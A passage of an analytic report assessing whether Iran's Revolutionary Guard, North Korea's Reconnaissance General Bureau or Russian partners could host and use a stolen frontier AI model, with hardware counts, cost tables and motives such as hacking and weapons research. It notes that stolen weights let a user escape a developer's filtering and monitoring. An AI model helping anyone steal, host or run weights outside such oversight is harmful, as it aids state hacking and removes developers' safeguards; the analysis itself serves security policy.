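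The ministry announced approval in principle for the first of these "AI operators" on 29 November 2026. IRIB News' *صدور مجوز نخستین اپراتور هوش مصنوعی ایرانی* (2026) describes the firm's intended role but does not mention any machines. One deputy minister said Iran needed domestic capacity because sanctions limited its access to computing abroad. In Javan's *چارچوب نظارتی در قالب اپراتور هوش مصنوعی* (2026), he also mentions a shortage of centralised state resources.

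A private operator could become a convenient host. According to IRIB News, Afshin has told AI companies that the state is their biggest customer, and the headquarters has approved a working group to connect them to state bodies without a tender. The Guard could then rent a closed server room with little paperwork. Some firms already work with the state in this way. In 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned Arvan Cloud, one of Iran's best-known cloud companies, for helping the government censor the internet.

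### What they would want it for

Iran got through the 2026 war without advanced AI of its own. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) finds that AI sped up Iran's existing hacking, propaganda and surveillance but did not create new capabilities. It also finds that Iran's most effective actions were missile and drone salvos and attacks on shipping. The company relied on public reports, and an 88-day internet blackout hid much of what happened inside the country, but it had several months of war to examine.

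The Guard's hackers have the clearest use for a better model. They already use commercial models such as Gemini and ChatGPT to help write code and deceptive messages. The security company HarfangLab studied RedKitten, a campaign against Iranian activists, and concluded that AI had let the hackers build it quickly but had not made up for their poor technical understanding.

A stolen frontier model might help the IRGC more with sabotage than with ordinary spying. In May 2026 a group that Recorded Future ties to the IRGC reprogrammed an Israeli industrial refrigeration system so that it would fail. The attackers needed to know both Windows programming and the physics of refrigerants. There is no direct evidence that they used AI, but a model with expert knowledge in many fields would make it easier to attack unfamiliar equipment.

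AI has helped Iran most with propaganda so far. One group needs about 24 hours to make a two-minute animated video with Lego-style figures, and a representative told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer. Iranian diplomats' accounts drew nearly a billion views in 50 days with posts that included AI-generated images and videos. Propaganda is still a weak reason to steal model weights. A stolen language model would improve the scripts and translations, but the work depends mainly on image, video and voice generators, which Iran can already get.

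Drones and missiles are an even weaker reason to host a stolen frontier model. The IRGC Navy has claimed to have more than 2,600 pieces of AI-enhanced equipment. But during the war, Iran stopped mentioning AI in its announcements about missile attacks, and Recorded Future found no public report that identified AI components in a downed Iranian drone. A frontier model would not run on a drone's small chips, but it could help engineers write guidance software or search technical papers, which would interest Malek Ashtar and the Guard's research organisation.

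Surveillance gives the intelligence agencies a stronger motive. Iran already uses facial recognition to identify people, but it still needs staff to read what they write. A language model is well suited to sorting and summarising millions of Persian messages, and one or two private servers would handle much of the work. This hardly requires a frontier model, though, because Qwen and DeepSeek can already do it.

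Iran would find it difficult to gain prestige from a stolen model. Afshin, who likes to cite rankings, said in June 2026 that Iran was between 12th and 14th in the world in AI science. Six months earlier, he had given its place in the Nature Index as 30th. A university could rename a stolen model and present it as Iranian, but given Sharif's record, few experts would believe that Iran had suddenly trained a model that matched the best American ones.

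### What Iran could run now

Before the strike, Sharif could probably have hosted a model the size of GigaChat 3.1 Ultra for private use. It had a working service, a fast network and engineers who ran more than 20 models. Those models had public designs, so it is less certain that the engineers could have adapted their software to a model with a secret design.

The engineers survived the loss of the machines and are now Iran's main advantage. The Guard could borrow from Sharif the few engineers it needs to run a model for its own use. It would need one server for a compressed model the size of GigaChat, and at least two or three for a model with 2.1 trillion parameters. Iran can probably assemble that many from rented, military and privately owned machines, although no public source shows that it has.

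Further training seems out of Iran's reach at present. Training even the smaller model requires about 110 accelerators with fast connections between them, and nobody has shown that Iran has that many in one place. Running a public service for a million people would be even harder.

Imports will not easily change this. According to an EU report cited by Iran International, the hardware for Iran's AI came mainly from the United Arab Emirates. Iran attacked the Emirates with hundreds of drones in 2026, so the Emirates now have good reason to watch what they sell.

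Spreading machines across several sites would help with private use of a model. After Iran named a planned AI campus near Abu Dhabi as a target, the Emirates decided to replace it with several smaller, hardened sites (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Iran has the same reason to disperse its machines. According to the Asia Society, the strikes also hit a Sepah Bank computing site in Tehran because of the bank's alleged ties to the military. A single server fits in an ordinary office building, and five sites could each run the smaller model with a total of 40 accelerators across them.

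Each site would need a complete copy, because a model divided between two cities would stop whenever either site went down. The extra copies would also raise the risk of a leak. Further training requires the accelerators to be in one place. Iran could protect a stolen model from air strikes by dispersing copies, or it could improve the model, but it would struggle to do both.

### Whether Russia would help

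Russia has already supplied Iran with AI software. Recorded Future summarises leaked company records used by Forbidden Stories, a group of investigative journalists. The records indicate that the Russian firm NtechLab licensed its facial recognition system, FindFace, to an Iranian start-up in 2019. Two years later, a company headed by an IRGC member took over and distributed licences in Iran, including to firms that supplied the IRGC, the defence ministry and the intelligence ministry. A stolen model could follow a similar route from a Russian institution to several Iranian users.

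Russia and Iran also cooperate on drones. Russia makes its own versions of Iran's Shahed, and in 2025 Ukraine found a small Nvidia Jetson module in a drone Russia had used. News reports say Russia sent Iran drone components and tactical advice during the 2026 war. Recorded Future considers it plausible that these included AI features but found no confirmation.

None of this has involved data-centre accelerators, which Russia is also short of. But three servers could determine whether the IRGC can host a large model at all, and losing them would hardly matter to Sber. Russia could spare them if it had a strong enough reason.

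A Russian host could more simply give Iran accounts on a model running in Russia, so Iran would need no accelerators. But the host could read every question the Guard asked, including questions about targets and weaknesses, and Russia would have to trust the Guard to keep the theft secret. Both sides might accept this for routine translation or code, but neither would gain much compared with Iran using a Chinese open-weight model on a server in Tehran.

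If the Guard obtained the weights itself, its best option would be a small site it controlled, perhaps at Imam Hossein University or in a rented room at a private data centre, with a few engineers from civilian universities. Russian servers would let the Guard run a larger model or more copies, but further training would require a cluster that Russia is unlikely to spare.

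## North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau

The Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB) might have to steal, host and use a model itself. A Russian or Iranian spy service that stole one could look for a host at a bank, a university or a private data centre, but North Korea has no company like Sber, and outsiders know of no computing centre there like the one Sharif University lost. The RGB's hackers have stolen billions of dollars, far more than the machines to run a model would cost. But the AI chips that researchers have publicly traced to North Korean laboratories date from 2016 to 2018.

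### An agency that answers to Kim Jong Un

North Korea created the RGB in February 2009 by merging the army's Reconnaissance Bureau with two departments of the ruling party. Collins (2026), in *The Reconnaissance General Bureau*, writes that the RGB sits under the army's General Staff but reports directly to Kim Jong Un. Two of its six main bureaus, with about 9,500 people between them, mostly prepare agents and commandos to enter South Korea. A third collects intelligence abroad. Hacking is newer, but Collins thinks it has grown in importance to the regime more than any other part of the RGB's work.

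The GRU and the SVR might each refuse to share a stolen model, but the RGB has a direct line to Kim, who could order it to give other agencies access or order a university to lend it engineers. Without such an order, the RGB would probably keep the model to itself, because North Korea's leaders have long made their intelligence agencies compete for favour and watch each other, as Collins describes.

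In September 2025 Pak Jong Chon, a senior military official in the ruling party, mentioned a "General Reconnaissance Information Bureau", a name North Korea had not used publicly before. South Korea's unification ministry presumed that this was an enlarged RGB with a bigger role in analysing foreign intelligence, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability*. The ministry suggested a connection with the spy satellite North Korea put into orbit in November 2023.

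Daily NK, a Seoul news outlet that relies on unnamed sources inside North Korea, gave much more detail. Its source said leaders made the decision in late June 2025 and that the enlarged bureau combines satellite images, intercepted signals, hacked material and agents' reports for weekly briefings. Only the new name comes from an official North Korean statement. If the rest is right, the bureau has more material to read than before, and a language model would help it read that material.

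### The hackers and their models

Security companies track the RGB's hackers under several overlapping names. Lazarus is the best known, for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the WannaCry worm of 2017. TraderTraitor, which many analysts consider part of Lazarus, steals cryptocurrency. Andariel targets military technology, and Kimsuky mostly spies on governments and on people who study Korea. The US Treasury has linked Lazarus, Andariel and Kimsuky to the RGB in its sanctions listings.

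South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a state think tank, put North Korea's cyber forces at about 8,400 people in August 2024, according to VOA's *북한 해킹조직, SI 활용 일상화…사이버 공격 고도화 우려*. The estimate covers the whole country, so the RGB may have fewer. VOA also reports Microsoft's finding that TraderTraitor, which Microsoft calls Jade Sleet, now routinely uses AI for tasks ranging from researching targets to writing malicious code. INSS knew of no case in which AI had run an entire North Korean operation.

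Most of that work could rely on models that foreign companies host, but in August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians said that Kimsuky had set up Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, programs that run AI models on a user's own computers. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026) adds that Kimsuky had software for searching documents with a model's help. Genians thought the tools could help the group analyse what it steals.

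This is the closest thing to public evidence that North Korean hackers already host a model, though it comes from one company. The scale is probably tiny. An open-weight model with eight billion parameters takes about 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on an ordinary gaming computer. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra is almost 90 times as large. Kimsuky's staff may have learned to install a model and connect it to their files, but running such a small one would not have taught them to spread a model across several servers.

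### Research Center 227

The RGB may have a unit better suited to the job. According to Daily NK, Kim ordered the bureau in late February 2025 to set up "Research Center 227", and work began on 9 March. The centre planned to recruit about 90 top graduates of leading universities and doctoral programmes. They would develop tools for other hackers, including AI-based ways to steal information and automated programs to collect and analyse it. The centre would also support RGB teams overseas around the clock.

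A centre like this would have more than enough people to run a frontier model for its own use. The recruits studied programming, automation and information security, which are useful for running servers. One or two of them would still have to learn how to adapt serving software to an unfamiliar model.

Daily NK's account of the centre depends on one anonymous person. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains*, a paper from an American website that studies North Korea, also mentions the centre, but it cites unspecified "reporting" without offering a second source. It places the centre near the universities that train North Korea's technical talent, such as Kim Chaek University of Technology and Kim Il Sung University. Daily NK places it in Pyongyang's Mangyongdae District, but both universities have their main campuses in other districts. Neither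 account mentions accelerators. The centre is plausible, but this evidence does not establish that it exists or what equipment it has.

### The universities and their chatbot

Kim Il Sung University in Pyongyang, North Korea's most prestigious university, renamed its Faculty of Information Science the AI Technology Research Institute in July 2025. Kim Chaek University of Technology trains engineers, some of whom become hackers. The State Academy of Sciences runs research institutes in many fields. All three could supply staff to an institution hosting a stolen model.

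In November 2026 the AI institute showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom, which it had developed with a North Korean technology company. Morales (2026), in *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*, calls the model homegrown, and a banner at the exhibition used the phrase "our style". But New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*, drawing on 38 North's analysis, says the team more likely built it on an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. 38 North thinks the chatbot probably runs on a closed national network.

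The developers revealed little about the chatbot's hardware. 38 North noted that some open-weight models run on modest PCs, but that the lack of any large data centre could limit the use of the most advanced models. Fountain of Wisdom is still relevant practice for hosting because its developers got a model working in Korean and English, put a filter in front of it and gave other people a way to use it.

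### Old graphics cards in scientific papers

The most specific evidence about the laboratories' hardware comes from the papers their scientists sometimes publish in international journals. AI papers often name the chip used in the experiments. Kim Min-jung, who heads a technology centre at INSS, looked for these details in two studies.

In the first, from November 2025, she reported that several papers named Nvidia cards or based experiments on the cards' performance. According to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025), the research covered face recognition, tracking several objects at once, speech synthesis and accent analysis. The scientists concentrated on lightweight programs that need little power or data. Parameter's *North Korea uses NVIDIA GPUs to advance AI research* lists one of the cards as a "GeForce RTX 2700". This is probably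 a mistake for the RTX 2070, since Nvidia has never sold an RTX 2700.

The second study, in June 2026, covered papers published between 2023 and 2026 by researchers at Kim Il Sung University, the State Academy of Sciences and the University of Sciences. The researchers had used Nvidia's Tesla P100 (a data-centre card from 2016) and RTX 2070 (a gaming card from 2018), as well as the Snapdragon 820 (a phone chip). According to ETtoday's *語音合成至人臉辨識* (2026), Kim Min-jung concluded that the laboratories had research servers and consumer cards for repeated experiments, but not necessarily a large AI facility. She thought the cards might have come through the second-hand market or other countries.

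A P100 usually has 16 GB of memory and an RTX 2070 has 8 GB. The phone chip is irrelevant to a large model. These are the numbers of cards needed to hold the two models used as examples earlier, with the 15% margin for 4-bit compression, and to train the smaller one further:

| Task | Tesla P100s | RTX 2070s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold a 702-billion-parameter model | 26 | 51 |
| Hold a 2.1-trillion-parameter model | 76 | About 150 |
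| Further training of the 702-billion-parameter model | 525 | 1,050 |

A single P100 could run a model of about 25 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, which is enough for a chatbot like Fountain of Wisdom. Twenty-six of them could run GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, but only at the few words a second estimated earlier for cards on an office network. A paper that names a card doesn't show how many the laboratory has, so the universities may not have enough to run even this slow version.

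### What the papers cannot show

North Korea's papers probably understate its hardware. An author who named a new Nvidia chip would reveal a breach of sanctions, and military researchers may not publish at all. The published topics also needed little computing power. One old graphics card can train a small face-recognition program, so a paper about such a program doesn't show what hardware the same laboratory could have used for a larger project. A few papers might instead overstate the country's hardware, if the researchers ran their experiments on a foreign university's machine.

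The papers are fairly good evidence of what equipment the universities have, because researchers tend to use the best they can get, and INSS reported nothing newer than 2018 in more than three years of papers. They are poor evidence of what the RGB has, because it could keep twelve modern servers in one room without telling anyone at Kim Il Sung University.

Other known shortages would affect a host less than they affect a developer. Yun Hun-hui (2025), in *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략*, finds that the country's closed network leaves its researchers short of data, and that they also lack energy and hardware. A stolen model has already been trained on somebody else's data, and a military site could run twelve servers on diesel generators. The shortage of chips would remain. South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said before he took office that North Korea had three semiconductor plants,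 whose chips go into its phones (RTVI's *КНДР работает над аналогом ChatGPT и отправляет ИИ-экспертов в Россию*), but there is no sign that these plants can make accelerators.

### What the stolen money could buy

Around 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor in a public statement quoted in Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026). The Justice Department gave the same total and described the thieves as North Korean military hackers, according to The Block's *DOJ moves to seize $1.2 billion from Binance hack* (2026).

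That one theft was about three times North Korea's estimated total for 2025. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports an estimate of $2 billion, about 59% of all cryptocurrency stolen worldwide that year. Most of it came from the exchange Bybit. The FBI put that theft at $1.5 billion, according to Reuters' *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack* (2025).

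Not everyone accepts the attribution of the Binance theft to North Korea. Protos' *US seizes $1.2 billion frozen after North Korean Binance hack* reports that Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister, called it a "grave political provocation". President Trump said at first that nobody knew whether North Korea was responsible. But stronger evidence than his offhand remark came on 12 November, when his Justice Department repeated the accusation and obtained a court order to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the money (The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026)).

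The thieves cannot spend all of the stolen money. Gulf News' *US moves to recover $1.1 billion stolen in Binance hack* reports that American authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return nearly $3 billion by late November, and that the analytics company Elliptic estimated about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the theft. Even if none of the frozen money is in those wallets, roughly $1 billion has gone elsewhere.

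The next table compares the full $6 billion with the cost of servers, again assuming that a server with eight modern accelerators costs $500,000.

| Use | Accelerators | Cost | Share of $6 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One copy of a 702-billion-parameter model | 8 | $0.5 million | 0.01% |
| Private use of a 2.1-trillion-parameter model, upper estimate | 96 | $6 million | 0.1% |
| Further training of that model, lower estimate | 320 | $20 million | 0.3% |
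| Public service with that model, upper estimate | 7,500 | $469 million | 8% |

A buyer under sanctions would pay more. If illegal suppliers charged ten times the normal price, twelve servers would cost $60 million, or 1% of the Binance haul. The RGB could afford that, but it would have to decide whether a model was a better use of the money than missiles.

Finding a supplier is the harder part. The graphics cards in the INSS studies show that some restricted chips reach North Korea, and Kim Min-jung suspects a supply network centred on China with links to South-East Asia. Daily NK's sources say that bodies under the RGB have contracts with Chinese trading companies for electronics and data-processing technology. None of this shows that a modern eight-accelerator server has arrived, and a dozen new servers are much harder to obtain than a few second-hand gaming cards.

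### Hosting the model abroad

The RGB could keep the servers for a stolen model in China or Russia rather than ship them to North Korea. American agencies say that North Korea has thousands of IT workers abroad, mostly in those two countries, and Daily NK's report on Research Center 227 mentions RGB hacking teams stationed overseas. These teams would be among the main users of the model, and a server in the same city would be convenient for them.

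North Korean hackers also rent servers. In an indictment unsealed in July 2024, American prosecutors said Andariel had spent ransom money on them. The Justice Department said in November 2026 that it had seized cloud infrastructure used in FaceStealer, a campaign in which North Korean hackers stole more than $400 million in 18 months using fake video calls. Ordinary servers like these would not run a frontier model, but some cloud companies rent out accelerators. At an assumed $3 an hour for each accelerator, a server with eight would cost about $210,000 a year.

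The FaceStealer seizure also shows the risk of renting servers. If American agents seized a rented server with stolen weights on it, the developer would have proof of the theft, and investigators might learn what the RGB had been asking the model. If that server held the only copy, the RGB would find the model far harder to replace than a confiscated attack server, which it could replace in a day.

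If the bureau hosted a stolen model in China or Russia, American police could not enter the building, but the local security services could, and they might want the model for themselves. China would also have to decide how much trouble it would accept for North Korea's sake.

Servers in Pyongyang would be safer from seizure than servers abroad. Overseas teams could still use them despite North Korea's few links to the internet, because a long answer is only a few dozen kilobytes of text. The RGB would probably do best to buy a few servers and keep them in North Korea, perhaps after testing the model on rented ones. Those servers could run a 2.1-trillion-parameter model for private use. The RGB could also pay for the 320 accelerators needed for further training, but no North Korean team has shown that it can train a model across that many.

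### IT workers at AI firms

North Korea may be getting some of the missing experience from foreign employers. Most of the IT workers it places in remote jobs under false identities are there to earn money. Some also have permission to steal intellectual property, according to 38 North, and some look specifically for jobs at AI companies. 38 North describes one worker who got an interview with an AI company through a recruiter in Florida, fed the interviewer's questions to a language model and read out its answers. On the same day, about 20 other companies expressed interest in hiring him for AI work.

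The case comes from an investigator's unpublished notes, and 38 North does not say that any of these workers has obtained a frontier model's weights. Most of the companies were probably customers of the big developers and had no such weights to steal. But an IT worker who spent a year keeping an AI firm's servers running would learn much of what he would need to help host a stolen model. The RGB would gain a useful engineer if he then returned to Pyongyang, even if he had stolen nothing.

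Hackers inside North Korea also seem to learn from foreign models. At a conference in December 2025, Park Min-ju, a South Korean specialist on the North, said that elite IT staff and hackers very probably used ChatGPT in their training, under supervision (Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* (2025)).

### Cooperation with Russia

Russia could provide training openly. In October 2026 Russia's education minister, Sergey Kravtsov, met his North Korean counterpart in Pyongyang. *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI* (Sokolin, 2026) and the headline of Interfax's *Россия и КНДР договорились наращивать взаимодействие в сфере ИИ и образования* (2026) both describe the result as an agreement on AI.

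The ministry's own statement, quoted in Sputnik's *Russia, North Korea Seeking to Deepen Cooperation in Education* (2026), is vaguer and lists AI among the subjects the ministers discussed, along with the upbringing of children. North Korean state media gave no details of the talks but reported that the two countries signed a document on a Russian education centre at a teacher-training university (The Korea Times' *N. Korea, Russia discuss ways to expand exchanges in education* (2026)). Kravtsov's ministry is responsible for schools, while a different ministry oversees Russia's universities. The October talks are therefore weak evidence of any help with large models.

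Kim Il Sung University's earlier cooperation agreements with the state universities of St Petersburg and Novosibirsk may matter more. Vedomosti reported that the universities signed them in September 2026. More than 240 North Koreans studied in Russia in the previous academic year, according to Vesti's *Россия и КНДР заключили соглашение о взаимном признании образования* (2026). In July 2025, the head of Kim Il Sung University's AI institute said it was sending students and researchers to Russia and other countries. KBS World's *Bắc Triều Tiên cử các chuyên gia* notes that the UN Security Council banned scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea in 2016. Neither Russia nor North Korea seems to be hiding these exchanges.

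Park Byung-hwan, a former South Korean diplomat in Moscow, told NK News that Russia could not supply North Korea with advanced chips because it has to import them itself. That is probably right for a large cluster, but Russia might still supply a few servers. North Korea has sent troops to fight for Russia, and the political scientist Kim Sang-bae, in *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, cites an international monitoring team's finding that Russia has given North Korea air-defence systems and electronic-warfare equipment since November 2024. If Russia is willing to give up air defences during a war, it might also give up two or three servers.

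### What the RGB would want from a model

The RGB's strongest reason to host a stolen model is to steal more money. With its own copy, the RGB could look for weaknesses in exchanges' software without a foreign company seeing its requests. If this led to one more campaign as profitable as FaceStealer, the proceeds would pay for twelve servers more than 60 times over. Still, North Korean hackers stole large sums before they relied much on AI, so the RGB does not need a frontier model to keep earning money.

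Weapons research is a second reason, and the Andariel case is the best evidence for it. In 2024 prosecutors charged Rim Jong Hyok, whom they described as a member of the group, over ransomware attacks on American hospitals. They said Andariel used the proceeds to fund break-ins at defence companies and government bodies. The hackers took more than 30 gigabytes of data from one American defence contractor, including unclassified technical information about materials used in military aircraft and satellites. On the day prosecutors announced the charges, American, British and South Korean agencies said Andariel belonged to the RGB's 3rd Bureau and stole such information to advance North Korea's military and nuclear programmes.

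Much of the contractor's data dated from 2010 or earlier, and neither the indictment nor the agencies' statement linked a particular file to a particular weapon. But the choice of targets makes little sense unless someone passes the material to weapons engineers. If the RGB already passes on documents, it could also pass on a model's answers, or give a few institutes accounts on the model. A model that could explain old documents in English and help write engineering software would also make previously stolen material more useful.

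The RGB could also demand a ransom from the developer or try to sell the weights, although it is unclear whether anyone would buy them. It has experience with extortion through Andariel's ransomware and IT workers who threaten former employers. Neither plan requires hosting the model, except briefly to prove that the files work. A sale or a public threat would reveal the theft, ending the secrecy that makes private use attractive.

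Surveillance is a weaker motive for the RGB. 38 North expects surveillance to remain a priority for the North Korean state, and some of the country's phones already take automatic screenshots, whose text a language model could sort through. But this work belongs mainly to the Ministry of State Security, North Korea's secret police, and a small open-weight model could do much of it on cards the country already has.

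## What a stolen model would add to the models already available

The institutions described so far can all download capable open-weight models, the best of which trail the closed American models by only a few months. A stolen model takes just as much hardware to run and carries a political risk that a downloaded one doesn't. If this is right, stealing a model makes little sense, and it hardly matters who could host one.

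This objection is strong for everyday work such as translation, summaries and ordinary programming, but weaker for a few tasks that intelligence services care about a great deal.

### What the candidates use now

In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models handled only 54% of the tokens on Yandex AI Studio, its platform for business customers, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen models handled 21.2%, DeepSeek's 13.5%, and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 7.5%. If these shares apply to the 597 billion tokens Yandex Cloud reported for those six months, the foreign models processed about 250 billion tokens. Cloud.ru, which belonged to Sber's group until 2022, also reported strong demand for Chinese models. The Chinese models are cheap, and Russian customers can pay for them more easily than for most Western services.

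Yandex already offers foreign models, including an American one, without having stolen any. Sharif University's platform in Tehran did the same before the air strike.

The GRU's hackers seem to have used a Chinese open-weight model in 2025. That July, the Ukrainian government notice *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (SSSCIP, 2025) described LAMEHUG, malware that used a language model to write its commands while it collected documents. Ukrainian specialists linked it to APT28 with moderate confidence. According to a translation of their advisory in the AI Incident Database, the model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and the malware reached it through the American company Hugging Face. A model with 32 billion parameters takes only about 16 GB at 4 bits, so the GRU could have run it on one good graphics card. It used someone else's service instead, perhaps because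 that was more convenient.

Iranian groups have mostly used American chatbots. APT42 used Gemini to develop and debug its hacking tools and to research its targets, according to the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Recorded Future reports that the CyberAv3ngers used ChatGPT to research industrial controllers, and that Ababil of Minab, a newer group probably tied to the intelligence ministry, used it to refine a script for an attack on an American vehicle-tracking service in April 2026.

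North Korea's UNC2970 used Gemini to research defence companies and their job roles so it could pose as a recruiter. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that APT45, a group that overlaps with Andariel, sent thousands of prompts about known software flaws. A South Korean specialist said at a conference covered by Korea JoongAng Daily that North Korean universities also use ChatGPT, though this was an expert's assessment rather than direct evidence.

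Google disabled the accounts it had linked to APT42 and UNC2970, then used what it had learned to make Gemini refuse similar requests. Hackers who downloaded an open-weight model and ran it themselves would avoid both measures just as well as hackers who ran a stolen one.

Google Threat Intelligence Group also said it had not observed the state-backed groups it tracks attacking frontier models directly in 2025. This fits the objection, since hackers who can get by with a Gemini account have little reason to attempt a very difficult theft. But Google can only report attacks it notices, and the period it covered ended before AI hacking ability jumped sharply in April 2026.

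### How far open models trail

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months.

This method favors open models. Epoch treats an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of comparisons made by resampling the test results. If the open model must score higher outright, the average lag is six months. Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, which is another reason to treat four months as a low estimate.

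The gap could be larger than it appears for two further reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Epoch's index also leaves out unreleased models, and a thief inside a developer's network might take one of those.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models with two open ones, of which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did better. These are the main estimates:

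| Test | Open model | Closed models it matched | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch's general index, January to May 2026 | The best one available each day | The leader at an earlier date | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI's 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
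| Epoch's hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The leader at an earlier date | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is higher than AISI's lower estimate. But the two organisations used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

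AISI considers its simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The networks also lack defenders who might notice an attack. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

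A later test suggests that this warning was justified. AISI and CAISI, an American government institute that also tests AI models, tested Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

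Measuring open models' lag behind closed ones in months can hide this kind of difference. An open model may score close to a closed one on most tasks but still fail at the final step, which a hacking unit needs most.

Open models are nevertheless good enough to be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. In another experiment, reported in October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. The gap between open and frontier models is even narrower for ordinary programming. The SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

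Even a host with very little hardware can benefit from this progress. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. North Korea's known cards are older and smaller than the best consumer ones, but a single newer card might help it more than a stolen model it could barely run.

### Cost and risk

The claim that a stolen model would need the same hardware may understate the difficulty of running it, because a secret design would need extra engineering and the model might also be larger. AISI estimated the price of a test that used 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, which include profit margins and don't measure hardware directly. But they give no reason to expect that a stolen American model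 would be cheap to run.

An institution with room for only one large model would have to choose between a stolen model and one already available. If the Guard had three suitable servers and used them all for stolen weights, it could not run Kimi K3 on them at the same time. The stolen model would have to be better than Kimi K3 at the Guard's own tasks, and stay better long enough to justify the effort.

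The political risk varies more between candidates. Yandex has foreign business to lose, so a free and legal Chinese model is much more attractive to it than a stolen one. The United States has already sanctioned the GRU, the Revolutionary Guard and the RGB, and has charged some of their alleged hackers, so one more accusation would change little for these organizations. Their governments might still worry about how the United States would respond to a theft, particularly if US officials considered the model a serious military threat.

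### How long the advantage would last

A stolen model loses its value as better open models appear. Suppose an agency steals a model on release day and needs two months to get it working. If open models match it six months after release, the agency has four months in which the stolen model is better than anything it could download. If it steals the same model three months before release, it has seven months.

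Further training could extend this period, but only Sber and Yandex have clearly shown that they can train models at this scale. Stealing the next model would also extend it, but Banerjee notes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that developers would probably tighten their security after a theft, so the thief might get only one chance. The blog post is short and, by Banerjee's account, hastily written, but it is one of the few direct discussions of what thieves would gain from weights.

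A four-month lead could be very valuable to a hacking unit, because a break-in can keep producing information for years after the model that helped with it is out of date. It could also be very valuable to someone who wants one specific harmful thing from a model, as in Nevo's example, but it is worth little to someone who wants better summaries of old emails.

### Models that developers restrict

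The models most worth stealing are those that developers withhold or restrict because of their hacking ability. Anthropic at first gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. The Czech cyber agency, NÚKIB, warned in *Nové AI frontier modely významně navyšují schopnost autonomně detekovat a zneužívat zranitelnosti* (2026) that the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws much more effectively than older models.

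A developer's restrictions can make a model less useful to hackers even when it is on sale. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A hacker might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, a weaker open model, than from the stronger closed American models. A host with stolen weights could run one of those stronger models without the developer filtering or monitoring its use.

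Defenders would reduce this advantage but not eliminate it. Software companies with early access to a restricted model can use it to find and fix the same flaws that a thief would look for. A stolen copy would be most useful in the weeks before they finish, and against organisations that install updates late or not at all, as small utilities and hospitals often do.

This use suits the Russian services and the RGB best. They already have skilled hackers who could check and apply the model's output, and private use takes a few servers at most.

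### Unreleased models for AI research

Banerjee sees the greatest value in a model that its developer uses internally to speed up AI research. One of Banerjee's examples is a model that makes this research five times as fast. A country that stole such a model could use it to improve its own models, which would help the country catch up with the leaders.

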